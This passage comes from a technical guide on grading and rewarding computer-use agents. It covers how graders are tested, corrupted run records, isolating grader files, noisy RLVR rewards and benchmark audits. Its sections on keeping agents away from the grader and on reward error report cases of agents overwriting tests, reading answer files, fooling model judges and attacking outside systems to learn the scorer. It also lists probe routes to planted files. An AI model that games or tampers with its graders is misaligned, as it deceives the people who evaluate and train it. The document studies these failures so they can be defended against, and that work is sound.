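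Grading a failed run twice and comparing the verdicts would have exposed the fault, and so would comparing the database before and after grading. Both tests are quick, and Chen recommends running them automatically as part of the harness's regular software tests. Reviewing the code isn't a substitute, since Zhu and colleagues had assessed τ-bench with their checklist and found no vulnerabilities in its implementation.

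Chen's tests didn't transfer to a second benchmark, AppWorld. The controls need a final state known to be correct, and AppWorld creates the reference solution's final state only while its own program is running. An outside harness couldn't rebuild that state from the recorded API calls. Of the 21 tasks set aside for testing, three appeared usable, but these were false positives caused by the faulty reconstruction. Chen therefore reports no detection rate for AppWorld. A builder can avoid this problem by letting an outside program run the reference solution and save the resulting database.

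### Corrupting the record of a run

The files that the harness saves for the grader can also be wrong. An update may never have reached the agent, or a file may be missing. Kadu and colleagues tested for this by altering copies of saved EnvOS runs and grading them again. In a correct run for order 1042, a tester could change the card in the saved refund row, delete half of the action list, or replace the name of the model that produced the run.

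People who have written a grader tend to think of the faults it already catches, so the team had GPT-6 specify one set of test cases. They gave it excerpts from the grading rules and a description of the files, but no code, earlier cases or results. Of the 56 cases it specified, the team excluded those that no saved run could support and those whose implementation did not match the specification, as judged by a second GPT-6 chat. This left 26 corruptions and 10 valid controls.

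For another set, an agent running Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview designed the cases and wrote the program that generated them. The team ran the program without reading it, and it produced 39 corruptions and 16 controls.

Kadu and colleagues compared three graders. The outcome scorer recalculates whether the agent met the task's requirements, using the saved state, the event history and the agent's final report. The full pipeline also applies the rules for whether a run is valid and compares the results of separately written programs. The simple check is a script of 108 lines for insurance and 143 for the clinic. It reads database snapshots and served pages as well as the access log, so it resembles the checks for order 1042, although they call it a raw-log baseline.

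| Cases | Grader | Corruptions caught | Counted as clean | No verdict or outside its scope | Valid controls rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6's design | Full pipeline | 24 of 26 | 0 | 2 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-6's design | Outcome scorer | 15 of 26 | 10 | 1 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-6's design | Simple check | 4 of 26 | 19 | 3 | 0 of 10 |
| Gemini's design | Full pipeline | 25 of 39 | 12 | 2 | 3 of 16 |
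| Gemini's design | Outcome scorer | 13 of 39 | 25 | 1 | 3 of 16 |
| Gemini's design | Simple check | 4 of 39 | 30 | 5 | 0 of 16 |

In the GPT-6 cases, the outcome scorer caught all four insurance corruptions that altered the outcome: a wrong amount, an approval out of sequence, a change to another claim and a wrong final report. The ten corruptions it counted as clean involved other facts about the run. In one, the agent had read a file it wasn't allowed to open, and in another, a different model than planned had done the work. The rows in the insurance database would be equally correct in both cases.

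The database state alone can show that order 1042 has the right refund, but not that the run was a fair test of the agent. To show that, the harness has to record which model ran, why the run stopped, which files the agent opened and whether anything crashed.

The simple check did so badly largely because it doesn't read most of these records. Kadu and colleagues also compared it with the pipeline on 12 clinic corruptions that the simple check was designed to detect, and each caught 11. They didn't test a simple check that also reads the harness's own records, and such a check might close much of the gap.

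Gemini's cases were harder for the pipeline, but some were poor tests. The team disputed 19 of the 56 expected verdicts. One supposed corruption was identical to the valid record, and several changed only a stored result that the pipeline recalculates or never uses. Without the disputed cases, the pipeline caught 25 of 29 corruptions, counted two as clean and accepted every control. The team was right to keep the original 25 out of 39 as the headline result, because excluding the disputed cases improved the score and the team chose them after seeing the scores.

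One of the two undisputed misses is worrying for anyone who relies on database state. Someone else's appointment had a different status in the saved final database, but the run's stored result recorded that nothing else had changed, and the pipeline didn't compare the two. In the shop, the same gap would let a run pass after the agent cancelled order 1043.

In an earlier challenge, GPT-6 had access to the code and wrote 18 corruptions and 10 valid controls. One of the team's programs for regrading saved runs accepted all 28, because it kept the saved verdicts on whether each run was valid and successful. The outcome scorer recalculated those verdicts and gave the expected result in every case. A grader that rechecks a run should work from the raw rows and events and use the saved verdict only for comparison.

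The simple script also caught a fault that the much more elaborate pipeline missed. The access log in one altered insurance run contained two approval requests, but the pipeline checked only that there was at least one. This is the same mistake as using `EXISTS` to check for a refund.

All these counts describe particular sets of altered files, often made from a handful of runs, so they aren't error rates for real use. The development record gives some idea of how often such work helps. The team's tests and audits found 11 defects in EnvOS, seven of which had already affected code that graded a saved run.

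### Keeping the agent away from the grader

A correct grader still gives unreliable scores if the agent can rewrite it or read the answers. SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, kept its tests in a password-protected ZIP file that the agent could access. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could list the file's contents and overwrite them without the password. It could therefore replace the tests with ones that always pass and score 100% without doing any tasks. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, had left the correct results in the processor's memory, where the code under test could read them.

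In the shop, the files to protect include the golden state, the checking code, the database password and the script that sets up the orders. It is safest to keep them on a different machine from the agent. The tester then has to try to reach them from the agent's side, because a single shared folder or open network port can still give the agent access.

In EnvOS, the 28 unsuccessful attempts by Kadu and colleagues to reach planted files covered three routes:

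- Fifteen attempts used the agent's operating-system account. They included opening the files directly, listing the folders above them, following a planted link, reading information about running programs, and querying the clinic portal's database.
- Eight went through the browser, using local file addresses, the pages that control the experiment, the interface for controlling the desktop, and a page that tried to send the browser to a forbidden site.
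- Five asked the model itself to fetch the files, through the same program that starts it in a real run.

These results rule out only the routes that the team tried. A new tool or a change in permissions could open another, so the tester should repeat the probes after every such change.

EnvOS also excludes any run in which the model uses its file-reading tool to open a file that the harness hasn't yet given it. The harness saved only the tool's name for other tool calls, so preventing unauthorized reading through those tools depends on the account's permissions.

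The tester could get similar evidence by planting a false answer file in the grader's folder that lists the refund for order 1042 as 81.37. No page in the shop displays that amount, so if it appears in `refunds` or in the transcript, the agent has almost certainly accessed the folder.

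## Turning the verdict into a reinforcement-learning reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts tasks, and training makes the behaviour that earns high scores, or rewards, more likely. A wrong verdict can therefore make the agent more likely to repeat whatever it did in that run, while in a benchmark it only miscounts one run. When a program computes the reward by checking the result, researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR became common in mathematics and programming, and database checks extend it to computer use.

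### From verdict to update

Many recent systems use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. On the refund task, one round of GRPO works as follows:

1. The harness restores the same starting state eight times, and the agent attempts the task in each copy.
2. The check gives each run a reward r, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
3. The training program computes each run's advantage, A = (r − mean) / standard deviation, over the eight rewards.
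4. An update makes the actions in runs with a positive advantage more likely and those in runs with a negative one less likely. The size of the push depends on the advantage.

If all eight runs get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, point out that the reward usually arrives only at the end of a run, after 50 to 200 steps. It doesn't show which actions led to success, so the update credits every action in a passing run, including the useless ones. They consider software interfaces well suited to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) because actions in software leave objective evidence, such as a confirmed database transaction, but they don't assume that such rewards are complete or impossible to game.

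### What grading errors do to the reward

Let p be the share of runs that truly succeed, a the false-pass rate and b the false-fail rate. The check then passes this share of runs:

q = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

If a pass earns 1 and a fail earns 0, and the check wrongly passes a fraction a of bad runs and wrongly fails a fraction b of good ones, then a good run earns 1 − b on average and a bad run earns a. The gap between them is 1 − a − b, which is 1 for a perfect check. When a and b add up to 1, good and bad runs earn the same on average, and when they add up to more than 1, bad runs earn more.

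In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) write the same result as an expected reward of a + (1 − a − b)r\*, where r\* is the correct reward. Subtracting the group mean removes the constant a and leaves a weaker version of the correct signal. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) shows that GRPO's division by the standard deviation distorts the signal further.

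The share of false passes depends heavily on the difficulty of the task:

| True success p | False-pass rate a | False-fail rate b | Runs that pass | Share of passes that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 10% | 6.7% | 73% |
| 2% | 5% | 0% | 6.9% | 71% |
| 2% | 1% | 10% | 2.8% | 35% |
| 50% | 5% | 10% | 47.5% | 5% |

In the first row, successful runs that the grader passes make up 0.02 × 0.90 = 1.8% of all runs, and false passes make up 0.98 × 0.05 = 4.9%. Eliminating every false fail would barely change the share of passes that are false, while cutting the false-pass rate to 1% would roughly halve it.

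GRPO also gives the largest advantages to passes that are rare in their group. Suppose all eight runs in a group fail the task and the check passes one by mistake. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.331. The false pass gets an advantage of 0.875 / 0.331, or about 2.65, and the other seven runs get about −0.38 each. A genuine success would get the same 2.65 if it were the only pass in its group, but only 1 if four of the eight runs passed. At a false-pass rate of 5%, about a third of groups with eight failures contain at least one false pass.

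### Random errors and repeatable loopholes

A reward can still work when 73% of the passes are false. If the errors fall on failed runs at random, every kind of failure receives an average reward of 0.05, while a correct refund receives 0.90. Over many groups, the updates from false passes tend to cancel out and the correct behaviour becomes more likely. The main drawback is slower and less steady learning.

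Now suppose that the check ignores the card, and the agent issues store credit in 5% of its runs. The overall false-pass rate is still about 5%, but store credit passes every time. It also starts out more common than the correct refund, and it earns 1 while the correct refund earns 0.90. Training would first make both more common as other failures declined, and then favour store credit. The recorded pass rate could rise towards 100% while true success fell towards zero.

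A query returns the same verdict whenever it reads the same rows, so most errors in a database check are repeatable. Late background jobs and overloaded servers cause some random errors, but a check that omits a column it should test makes the same error in every run.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested the effect by planting errors in a checker for simple arithmetic tasks. Gupta and Joshi (2026) report the results in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after training with a correct checker. When it accepted answers that opened with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time offered too little advantage over an honest answer, so the model didn't exploit it. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* concludes that overall measures such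 as the error rate or 1 − a − b don't reliably predict what training will do.

Training can teach the agent an error in the reference answer only if the agent sometimes makes that error itself. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) distinguishes wrong reference answers that the model can produce from those it can't. If the golden state for order 1042 wrongly lists card B and the agent never refunds card B, every run fails, so the advantages are zero and the agent learns nothing from the task. If the agent occasionally refunds card B, training reinforces the mistake.

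Models can learn to exploit loopholes in a grader that nobody planted. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a model judge could be fooled by stock openings, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became "Thought Process:". In another, a model that could overwrite its evaluator ended up cheating in 99.9% of its attempts and solving 1.2% of the problems. An audit of scripted graders for tool-using agents found exploit rates between 0% and 22.3% across 13 leading models. Hardening such graders cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering task success. The research organisation METR (August 2026) reported that agents in a July 2026 evaluation attacked outside systems, apparently to learn how the scorer worked.

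A false-pass rate measured before training can also become outdated. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that rejected 68% of wrong outputs from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. The tester should therefore keep regrading a sample of the agent's latest runs with a slower, trusted check. If the training reward rises while results on the trusted check stay flat, that suggests a loophole. Occasionally using the trusted check as the reward may not close it. With the planted triggers, doing so every ten steps meant that learning was delayed rather than stalled, but preventing a collapse required doing so every two steps.

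### How much error training tolerates

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) report some of the most encouraging results in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, using the share of unit tests passed as the reward. They reversed every test result in a random share of the groups, chosen afresh each time. With correct rewards, the model scored 0.890 on 90 held-out problems. The score stayed within one percentage point of this with up to 20% of groups reversed, fell by about two points at 30%, and dropped substantially at 40%. The sample is small, and the interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

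Reversing a whole group is a mild error because it exactly flips the sign of each advantage. If 20% of groups are reversed, there are four correct updates for each reversed one, so 60% of the signal remains on average. When the team reversed 10% of runs individually, the best score was 0.864, compared with 0.900 for correct rewards. Replacing the tests with a model judge gave 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter model and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. A check that omits the card has a persistent blind spot, which Plesner and colleagues say their controlled experiments don't model.

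Other studies used different kinds of error. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 programming problems and reversed verdicts on individual runs. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct reference answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) also trained on the model's own wrong answers. It attributes some earlier findings of tolerance to error to the presence of correct answers in the supposedly wrong data. These wrong answers resemble a faulty golden state, because the model is rewarded for the same mistake each time it attempts the task. The table includes figures that Gupta and Joshi give for *Rate or Fate?* and *Noisy Data is Destructive*.

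| Study | Error in the reward | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Rate or Fate?* | Gap of 0.3, mainly from false fails | 16.0% of problems solved, against 20.8% with correct rewards |
| *Rate or Fate?* | Gap of 0.3, mainly from false passes | 14.6% solved |
| *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* | Up to 70% wrong answers | Qwen copes in mathematics and science |
| *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* | 50% wrong answers | Llama gets worse, as does Qwen on graph problems |
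| *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* | 10% wrong answers | Loss of 1.5 points across five mathematics benchmarks |
| *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* | 100% wrong answers | Loss of 9.8 points |

Applying any of these thresholds to the shop would be risky because 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that train a model use one from the Qwen family, and Qwen can improve under rewards that carry no information. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on one mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The gains from random rewards largely did not appear in other model families. Researchers still dispute the cause, but one explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test problems.

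Gupta and Joshi also write that no studies have yet tested how grading errors affect training on agent tasks. The computer-use experiment ZeroGUI is at least a partial exception, since false passes from a model judge destabilised training.

### Correcting for known error rates

A check may pass a fraction a of bad runs and fail a fraction b of good ones. A tester who knows both rates can replace the reward r, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, with (r − a) / (1 − a − b). With a = 0.05 and b = 0.10, a pass becomes about 1.12 and a fail about −0.06. Good runs then average 1 and bad runs average 0, as they would with a perfect check.

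However, GRPO's normalisation cancels this correction. Shifting and rescaling all eight rewards leaves their advantages unchanged, so the lone false pass still gets 2.65. Cai and colleagues therefore use the corrected value in place of the normalised advantage. They also propose a version that needs only b and weights a pass by b and a fail by b − 1. To estimate b, they send a random sample of rejected answers to a second verifier.

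Their results show that correcting the rewards can improve training. In one test, the checker's errors depended on how the model formatted its answer. The model averaged 20.3% on six mathematics benchmarks before training and 17.6% after training on the uncorrected rewards, but over 31% with either correction. With a real rule-based checker, the second correction raised scores by 1.4 to 2.4 points across four models. All four models scored lower when trained on rewards taken directly from a model judge than on the rule-based rewards, and Llama-3.2-3B fell from 12.6% before training to 8.7%.

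Neither correction closes a loophole, because both formulas assume that every failed run is equally likely to pass the check. A run that refunds to store credit and always passes would still receive the full reward of 1.12 each time, so the tester has to add the card to the check.

### CUA-Gym: writing rewards for thousands of tasks

*CUA-Gym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) automates the writing of rewards for computer-use training. It has 32,112 tasks according to the paper and 32,122 according to the project's homepage. Each task combines an instruction, a starting state and a reward program. The tasks run in 16 desktop applications and 94 mock web applications, whose state a program can set, read and reset.

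The main risk is that an AI agent writing both the solution and the reward will test for traces of its own solution. For order 1042, it might look for the receipt number that its script happened to insert, and a correct refund with another number would fail. Wang and colleagues divide the work between two coding agents:

1. A generator writes one script that creates the starting state and another that produces the finished state. It runs them on separate virtual machines.
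2. A discriminator writes the reward program from the instruction and background information about the task. It can inspect the data on both machines, but an information barrier keeps it from seeing the generator's scripts or working folder.
3. An orchestrator accepts the task only if both scripts run, the finished state scores 1, the starting state scores 0 and the reward program contains no forbidden shortcut. Forbidden shortcuts include setting a success flag without a test and awarding points merely because a file exists.
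4. If any condition fails, the generator gets written feedback and the agents try again, for up to five rounds.

A panel of models then reviews the accepted tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempts them. The panel rejected about 3,100 tasks, and the attempts eliminated another 1,278 as unsolvable or trivial. The team also compares the reward program's scores with those of a model judge that looks at the final screenshot. If the scores differ too much, the discriminator revises the program. The judge doesn't set the reward during training.

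These safeguards include the equivalents of a reference solution and a do-nothing run, but the acceptance conditions don't require testing a near miss. A reward that ignores the card would score the finished state 1 and the starting state 0, so it could meet every condition. Shi and colleagues tried 38 model-written checks on corrupted documents. All 38 had given the reference answer full marks, and 25 gave the corrupted versions full marks too. The other 13 detected the error but averaged it with other items, which lowered the score by only 0.4% to 10.7%. CUA-Gym's process is stricter, but its rewards would benefit from the same test.

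Wang and colleagues first trained their models to imitate 3,578 successful runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6. They then applied reinforcement learning on 10,858 of the tasks using GSPO, a method related to GRPO that treats each run as a unit when limiting the size of an update.

| Model | OSWorld-Verified, before | OSWorld-Verified, after | WebArena, before | WebArena, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 54.5% | 62.1% | 40.8% | 44.5% |
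| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 62.2% | 72.6% | 54.0% | 56.0% |

The smaller model already scored about 53% on OSWorld-Verified when reinforcement learning began, so imitation doesn't explain its later gain. Training on 12,000 tasks gave better results than training on 3,000 or 1,400. The improvement on benchmarks with their own graders is good evidence that the agents learned more than how to satisfy CUA-Gym's reward programs. But it doesn't show how much the information barrier helped, which would require a comparison with training on rewards written without one. Each of the largest runs used a single random seed. A comparison with random rewards would also be useful, because such rewards improved an earlier Qwen model.

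During training, the agents also began to issue several actions per turn, although nobody had asked them to, and this shortened runs by 33% to 45%. Wang and colleagues attribute the change to the step limit, since a run that finishes in time earns more reward than one that doesn't. They found that the agents grouped predictable sequences, such as opening a menu and choosing "Export", but not actions whose results they needed to see before continuing.

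The rewards depend only on the final state. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such rewards can't distinguish a clean edit from a destructive sequence that ends with the same data. An agent that cancels order 1043 and then restores it would receive the full reward, unless the reward also included a check on the audit log.

### Binary or partial reward

On a hard task, an agent often learns nothing from a pass-or-fail reward. If its true success rate is 2%, 85% of groups of eight attempts contain no success. Partial credit gives the agent something to learn from in those groups.

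Shi and colleagues criticise all-or-nothing scoring in OSWorld 2.0, a successor to OSWorld with longer tasks. In one task, the agent must read e-mails, find an approval letter among decoys and compile a checklist across ten files. The grader compares the result with one reference file and returns 0 or 1. A leading model scored 0, with no credit for the steps it completed, while two weaker models scored 1. This doesn't prove that the grader is wrong, because stronger models sometimes fail tasks that weaker ones pass.

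Partial credit creates loopholes if each part is easy to satisfy. Shi and colleagues describe graders that search a document for the right numbers without checking what those numbers refer to. An agent can score 1.0 by listing the numbers without building the table it was asked for. Weak checks that content existed gave scores of over 80% to blank templates and unedited files. One task checked for the same figure in a spreadsheet, a report and a set of slides, so a single answer earned credit three times.

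A database check can ignore structure in the same way. Suppose the reward gives a third of a point if any refund row has order number 1042, a third if any has the amount 80.00 and a third if any has card A. An agent could earn the full point by issuing several wrong refunds, so all three conditions have to apply to the same row.

Group normalisation can also give a partial success the same advantage as a full one. Suppose a reward gives 0.5 for cancelling order 1042 and 0.5 for the refund. In a group of eight runs, one cancels the order without refunding it and the other seven do nothing. The mean is 0.0625 and the standard deviation about 0.165, so the half-finished run gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as a full success would get in its place. Lowering the credit to 0.1 wouldn't help, because the mean and standard deviation would shrink in proportion. Training would push the agent towards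 cancelling the order without refunding it, leaving the customer with neither.

The reward should therefore give partial credit only for states from which someone could safely continue. Finding the right order might earn some credit if the log records it, while a cancellation without a refund should earn none. Shi and colleagues recommend combining item scores with strict conditions that fail the whole result if a central fact is wrong. For order 1042:

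reward = gate × share of items completed

The gate is 1 if any refund issued went to card A for the right amount and no other order changed, and 0 otherwise. A run that fails the gate gets no credit for its progress, so the tester should reserve gates for errors that make the result unacceptable. OpenComputer, whose reward is the share of checks that pass, could add such a gate and keep its other checks.

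### Penalties for collateral change

The closed-world rule identifies changes that the task didn't permit, but training also requires a reward value for runs that make them. If a run that cancels order 1043 earns 0, it scores no worse than a run that fails without changing anything, so the agent has little incentive to prefer the harmless failure. A negative reward for the cancellation provides that incentive.

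If the penalty for damage is too large, the agent learns to do nothing. An attempt that succeeds with probability s and causes damage with probability d has an expected reward of s − λd, where λ is the penalty. Doing nothing has a reward of 0. With s = 2% and d = 10%, an attempt is worthwhile only if λ is below 0.2. If s rises to 60% and d stays the same, the limit rises to 6. A builder can therefore start with easier tasks, or start with a small penalty and increase it as the agent improves.

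Consistent false fails also influence behaviour. Gupta and Joshi describe models that learned to answer in Chinese because the checker rejected English. If the shop's allowed list omits internal notes, a penalty would teach the agent to stop writing them, even though the shop owner finds them useful. It is safer to inspect a sample of unexplained changes before penalising them.

### Which runs to leave out

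Some runs end because the server crashed or the grader couldn't read a table. If the training program records these as failures, it discourages whatever the agent did in those runs. Suppose a group has two passes, four failures and two invalid runs. Scoring the invalid runs as 0 gives each of them an advantage of −0.58. Excluding them removes their effect on training and gives each pass an advantage of 1.41 and each failure −0.71.

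If training excludes invalid runs, an agent could avoid a bad reward by making a run invalid. For example, if it issues a wrong refund and then crashes the shop, excluding the run means that training never discourages the crash. The harness should exclude a run only when its own records show a cause outside the agent's control. It should also track how often it excludes runs, because a rising rate may mean that the agent has learned to trigger the exclusion.

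Running out of steps is harder to classify. If the step limit is a deliberate part of the task, as it often is in computer use, exceeding it is a failure. If the limit exists only to save computing costs, the run might have succeeded with more steps. Gupta and Joshi report that leaving truncated answers out of language-model training helps when the length limit is short but not when it is long.

### When a final state is too coarse

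Ant Group's *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026) argues that pass-or-fail labels based on the final state aren't enough for open-ended tasks. In one example, an agent has to publish a post in a particular group. A run that enters the group and fills in the correct text but runs out of steps gets the same label as one that never opens the application. A final-state label also doesn't distinguish an agent that correctly reports a task as impossible from one that couldn't do a task that was possible.

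UI-Venus-2's judge extracts the main requirements from the instruction and looks for each one in successive parts of the recording. It then classifies the run as completed, partial, infeasible or failed. A separate judge labels individual actions as correct, exploratory, ineffective or incorrect. It uses only the information available before the action, so a reasonable attempt that leads nowhere doesn't count as a mistake.

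This is a good argument for giving more than a single bit of feedback, but much of that feedback doesn't require a model judge. A state diff can list which changes a run completed, an audit log can show whether the agent opened the right group, and a tester who seeded the data knows whether the task is possible. Ant Group accepts that rule-based checks work well when the final outcome can be read precisely. It also uses the whole-run classifications to select and repair training data, not as direct training labels. Its 27-billion-parameter model reaches 80.5% on OSWorld-Verified, up from 62.0% for the model it started from. The team also changed the tasks, environments and training stages, so that gain can't be credited to the judges alone.

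*WebGym* trains agents directly on the outcomes of their runs on live websites, which a model grades against a rubric. The training method, REINFORCE, makes the actions in passing runs more likely and gives failed runs no weight. Training raised Qwen3-VL-Instruct-8B's success rate on unfamiliar websites from 26.2% to 42.9%. GPT-5, without this training, scored 29.8%.

The rubrics make the judge stricter. One task asked which food groups a diet excludes and why each is excluded. A judge that saw only the task description passed an answer with general reasons, while the rubric-based judge failed it for not giving a reason for each group. A human evaluator agreed with the rubric-based judge. *WebGym* reports that some rubrics are too strict, which makes learning slightly less efficient. With REINFORCE, wrongly failing a run only loses a training example, but a wrongly passed run counts as much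 as a real success.

WebGym shows that an agent can learn a lot from an imperfect judge, and on live websites there may be no alternative. But an agent trained to satisfy a judge may also get better at misleading it, which makes it hard to know how much of the improvement is real. A builder who trains on judged outcomes can test for this by running the trained agent on applications with readable databases and scoring it from the database state instead of the judge's verdict.

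## Auditing verdicts and reporting a benchmark score

A grader can pass all its tests and still misjudge real agents, which do things the scripted tests don't cover. Before publishing a score, the tester should take a sample of finished runs, work out the right verdict for each by hand, and count how often the grader's verdict was different.

### Sampling passes and fails separately

Imagine that the shop now has a whole set of tasks like order 1042, and that an agent has passed 600 of its 1,000 runs. False passes make that score too high and false fails make it too low, so the tester draws one sample from the 600 passes and another from the 400 fails. Let S be the reported success rate, v the share of audited passes that were really failures, and w the share of audited fails that were really successes. Then

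corrected success = S(1 − v) + (1 − S)w.

With S = 0.60, v = 0.05 and w = 0.10, this gives 0.57 + 0.04 = 0.61. The reported score was only one point too low because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. But about 70 of the 1,000 verdicts are wrong (30 false passes and 40 false fails), which matters to anyone who uses the verdicts individually, for example as training rewards.

The training formulas need false passes as a share of the runs that truly failed, and false fails as a share of the runs that truly succeeded. The shares v and w have different denominators, so they can't be used instead. Here the 30 false passes are 7.7% of the 390 runs that truly failed, and the 40 false fails are 6.6% of the 610 that truly succeeded.

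The correction also has a margin of error. If auditors check 100 passes and 100 fails, the audit adds a standard error of

√(S²v(1 − v)/100 + (1 − S)²w(1 − w)/100) ≈ 0.018,

or about 3.5 points either way at 95% confidence. A correction of one point is well within that, so the tester should publish the original 60% next to the corrected 61%, with the audit counts. Extra audits help most in whichever group is larger or has more errors.

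The tester needs separate samples for each agent, because a faulty grader can favour one agent over another. The reset defect in τ-bench's grader, for example, inflated some agents' scores by almost ten points more than others'.

Auditors shouldn't see the grader's verdict or the agent's name, since either can sway them. Shuffling the passes and fails into one list helps hide the verdicts. Auditors need the snapshots and logs as well as the transcript, or the "Refund submitted" banner could mislead them too.

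An audit can be faulty without anyone noticing. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) warns that readers can't tell from the published numbers whether an audit found no problem or looked at the wrong thing. In one of its own early reruns, a language model got a perfect score on a multiple-choice test because the loading code always put the correct answers first. A tester can guard against faulty audits by mixing in a few scripted runs with a known verdict and checking that the auditors label them correctly.

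### An audit of 150 failed runs

Dong and colleagues did this kind of audit on public runs recorded as failures on five benchmarks. They sampled runs with a fixed random procedure that spread the sample across agents and, for OSWorld, across applications. They sorted each run into one of four groups: the agent really failed, the checker rejected a success, the task was broken, or there was too little evidence to tell.

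GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet independently labelled all 150 runs. Two groups of people then labelled 104 of the runs without seeing the models' answers or each other's. Those 104 included every run the models had disagreed on, plus 30 they had agreed on. The other 46 runs kept the label both models had given them.

The audit found that 23 of the 150 fail verdicts, or 15.3%, were wrong. Sixteen were false fails and seven came from broken tasks. Another five runs remained unclear. The percentages in the table are shares of the audited fails, and the intervals are calculated from the counts.

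| Benchmark | Fails audited | False fails | 95% interval for false fails | Broken tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 (14.0%) | 7–25% | 2 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 (21.7%) | 10–42% | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 (13.0%) | 5–32% | 0 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0–14% | 0 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 0–14% | 5 |

The benchmarks have different flaws. WebArena's false fails came from matching text. In one case, the checker rejected an agent's correct list of the five posts that recommended a single book. OSWorld's scripts failed to accept valid alternative solutions, and one of its tasks asked for the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery. On AssistantBench, which uses the open web, agents ran into dead search engines and CAPTCHAs.

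A broken task shouldn't count as a success or a failure, so the tester should remove it from both the passes and the total for every agent, and report how many tasks were removed.

The 15.3% figure depends a good deal on who labelled the runs. On the 104 runs that everyone labelled, the share of wrong verdicts was 7.7% by Claude's labels, 13.5% by GPT-5.5's, and 13.5% and 20.2% by those of the two human groups. Those were the harder runs, so the spread would probably be smaller on a typical sample. But the published interval of 10.4% to 22.0% covers only sampling error, not differences between annotators. The annotators also knew that every run had been graded a failure, since the labels refer to that verdict.

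When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots, GPT-5.5 found 8 false fails instead of 14, and Claude found 6 instead of 10. An auditor with only a text log may therefore miss many of the grader's mistakes.

### What a fail-only audit can't show

The sample contains no passes, so it gives no estimate of v and can't be used to correct a score. If an agent scores 70% on OSWorld and 14% of its fails are false, its score should rise by 0.30 × 14% = 4.2 points. But if 6% of its passes are also false, the score should fall by 0.70 × 6% = 4.2 points, and the two corrections cancel. Dong and colleagues say that the audit of passes remains to be done.

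*OmniStepBench* (2026), a benchmark graded partly by a model judge, reviews positive scores that look suspicious, such as credit for an empty output. A second model from a different family reads the run and sets the score to zero if the evidence doesn't support it. The audited score is (1 − h)s, where s is the original score and h is 1 for unsupported credit and 0 otherwise. This procedure can only lower a score, so it can't correct cases where the judge wrongly failed an agent.

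An audit of 24 of WorkArena's fail verdicts found no errors, but the checker's true error rate on fails could still be well above zero. The usual formula for a confidence interval gives a width of zero when there are no errors, which would imply certainty. D'Oro and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which avoids this problem. For zero errors in n runs, its upper limit is z²/(n + z²), where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With n = 24, the limit is 3.84 / 27.84, or 13.8%. Even if the checker were wrong about one fail in ten, a sample of 24 would contain no errors about 8% of the time. Bringing the limit below 2% would take 189 audited fails with no errors.

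*The Illusion of Evaluation* (2026) makes the general point that a finite test set without failures isn't evidence that failures are absent, unless the tester can justify how the cases were chosen and what they represent. But one verified case of serious harm can be enough to contradict a claim of safety, even if nobody knows how common such harm is.

A low share of false fails is also weak evidence about false passes, because a final-state check like WorkArena's may reject little correct work and still miss collateral changes. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) examines WorkArena's checker for this problem. The natural next step for any benchmark in the table would be to audit a hundred passes by inspecting the database.

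### When the stored records can't settle a verdict

Auditing a verdict requires finding out what happened, which is often impossible because the benchmark kept the verdict and discarded the data behind it.

Gao and Zhou (2026), in *Can Agent Benchmarks Support Their Scores?*, deal with this by giving a range instead of a single score. They turn each benchmark's own definition of success into a checklist for each task, then compare it with the stored records of each run. The records can support a pass, contradict it, or leave it undecided. With P supported passes and U undecided runs out of N in all, the evidence bound is

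P/N to (P + U)/N.

The lower end treats every undecided run as a failure, and the upper end treats every one as a success.

| Benchmark | Reported score | Evidence bound | Undecided | Conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 61.0% | 15.9–65.9% | 50.0% | 2 |
| τ³-bench, retail | 77.0% | 70.7–71.0% | 0.3% | 24 |
| AppWorld | 73.3% | 73.3% | 0% | 0 |
| AgentDojo | 80.7% | 63.7–80.3% | 16.7% | 4 |
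| MiniWoB | 40.0% | 39.3% | 0% | 2 |

AndroidWorld has by far the widest range. Its percentages are consistent with 82 runs (two agents on 41 tasks), 50 of which the benchmark passed. The records support only 13 passes and leave 41 runs undecided, so the score could be anywhere from 13/82 to 54/82. The range is this wide mainly because the records lack the phone's state after the run.

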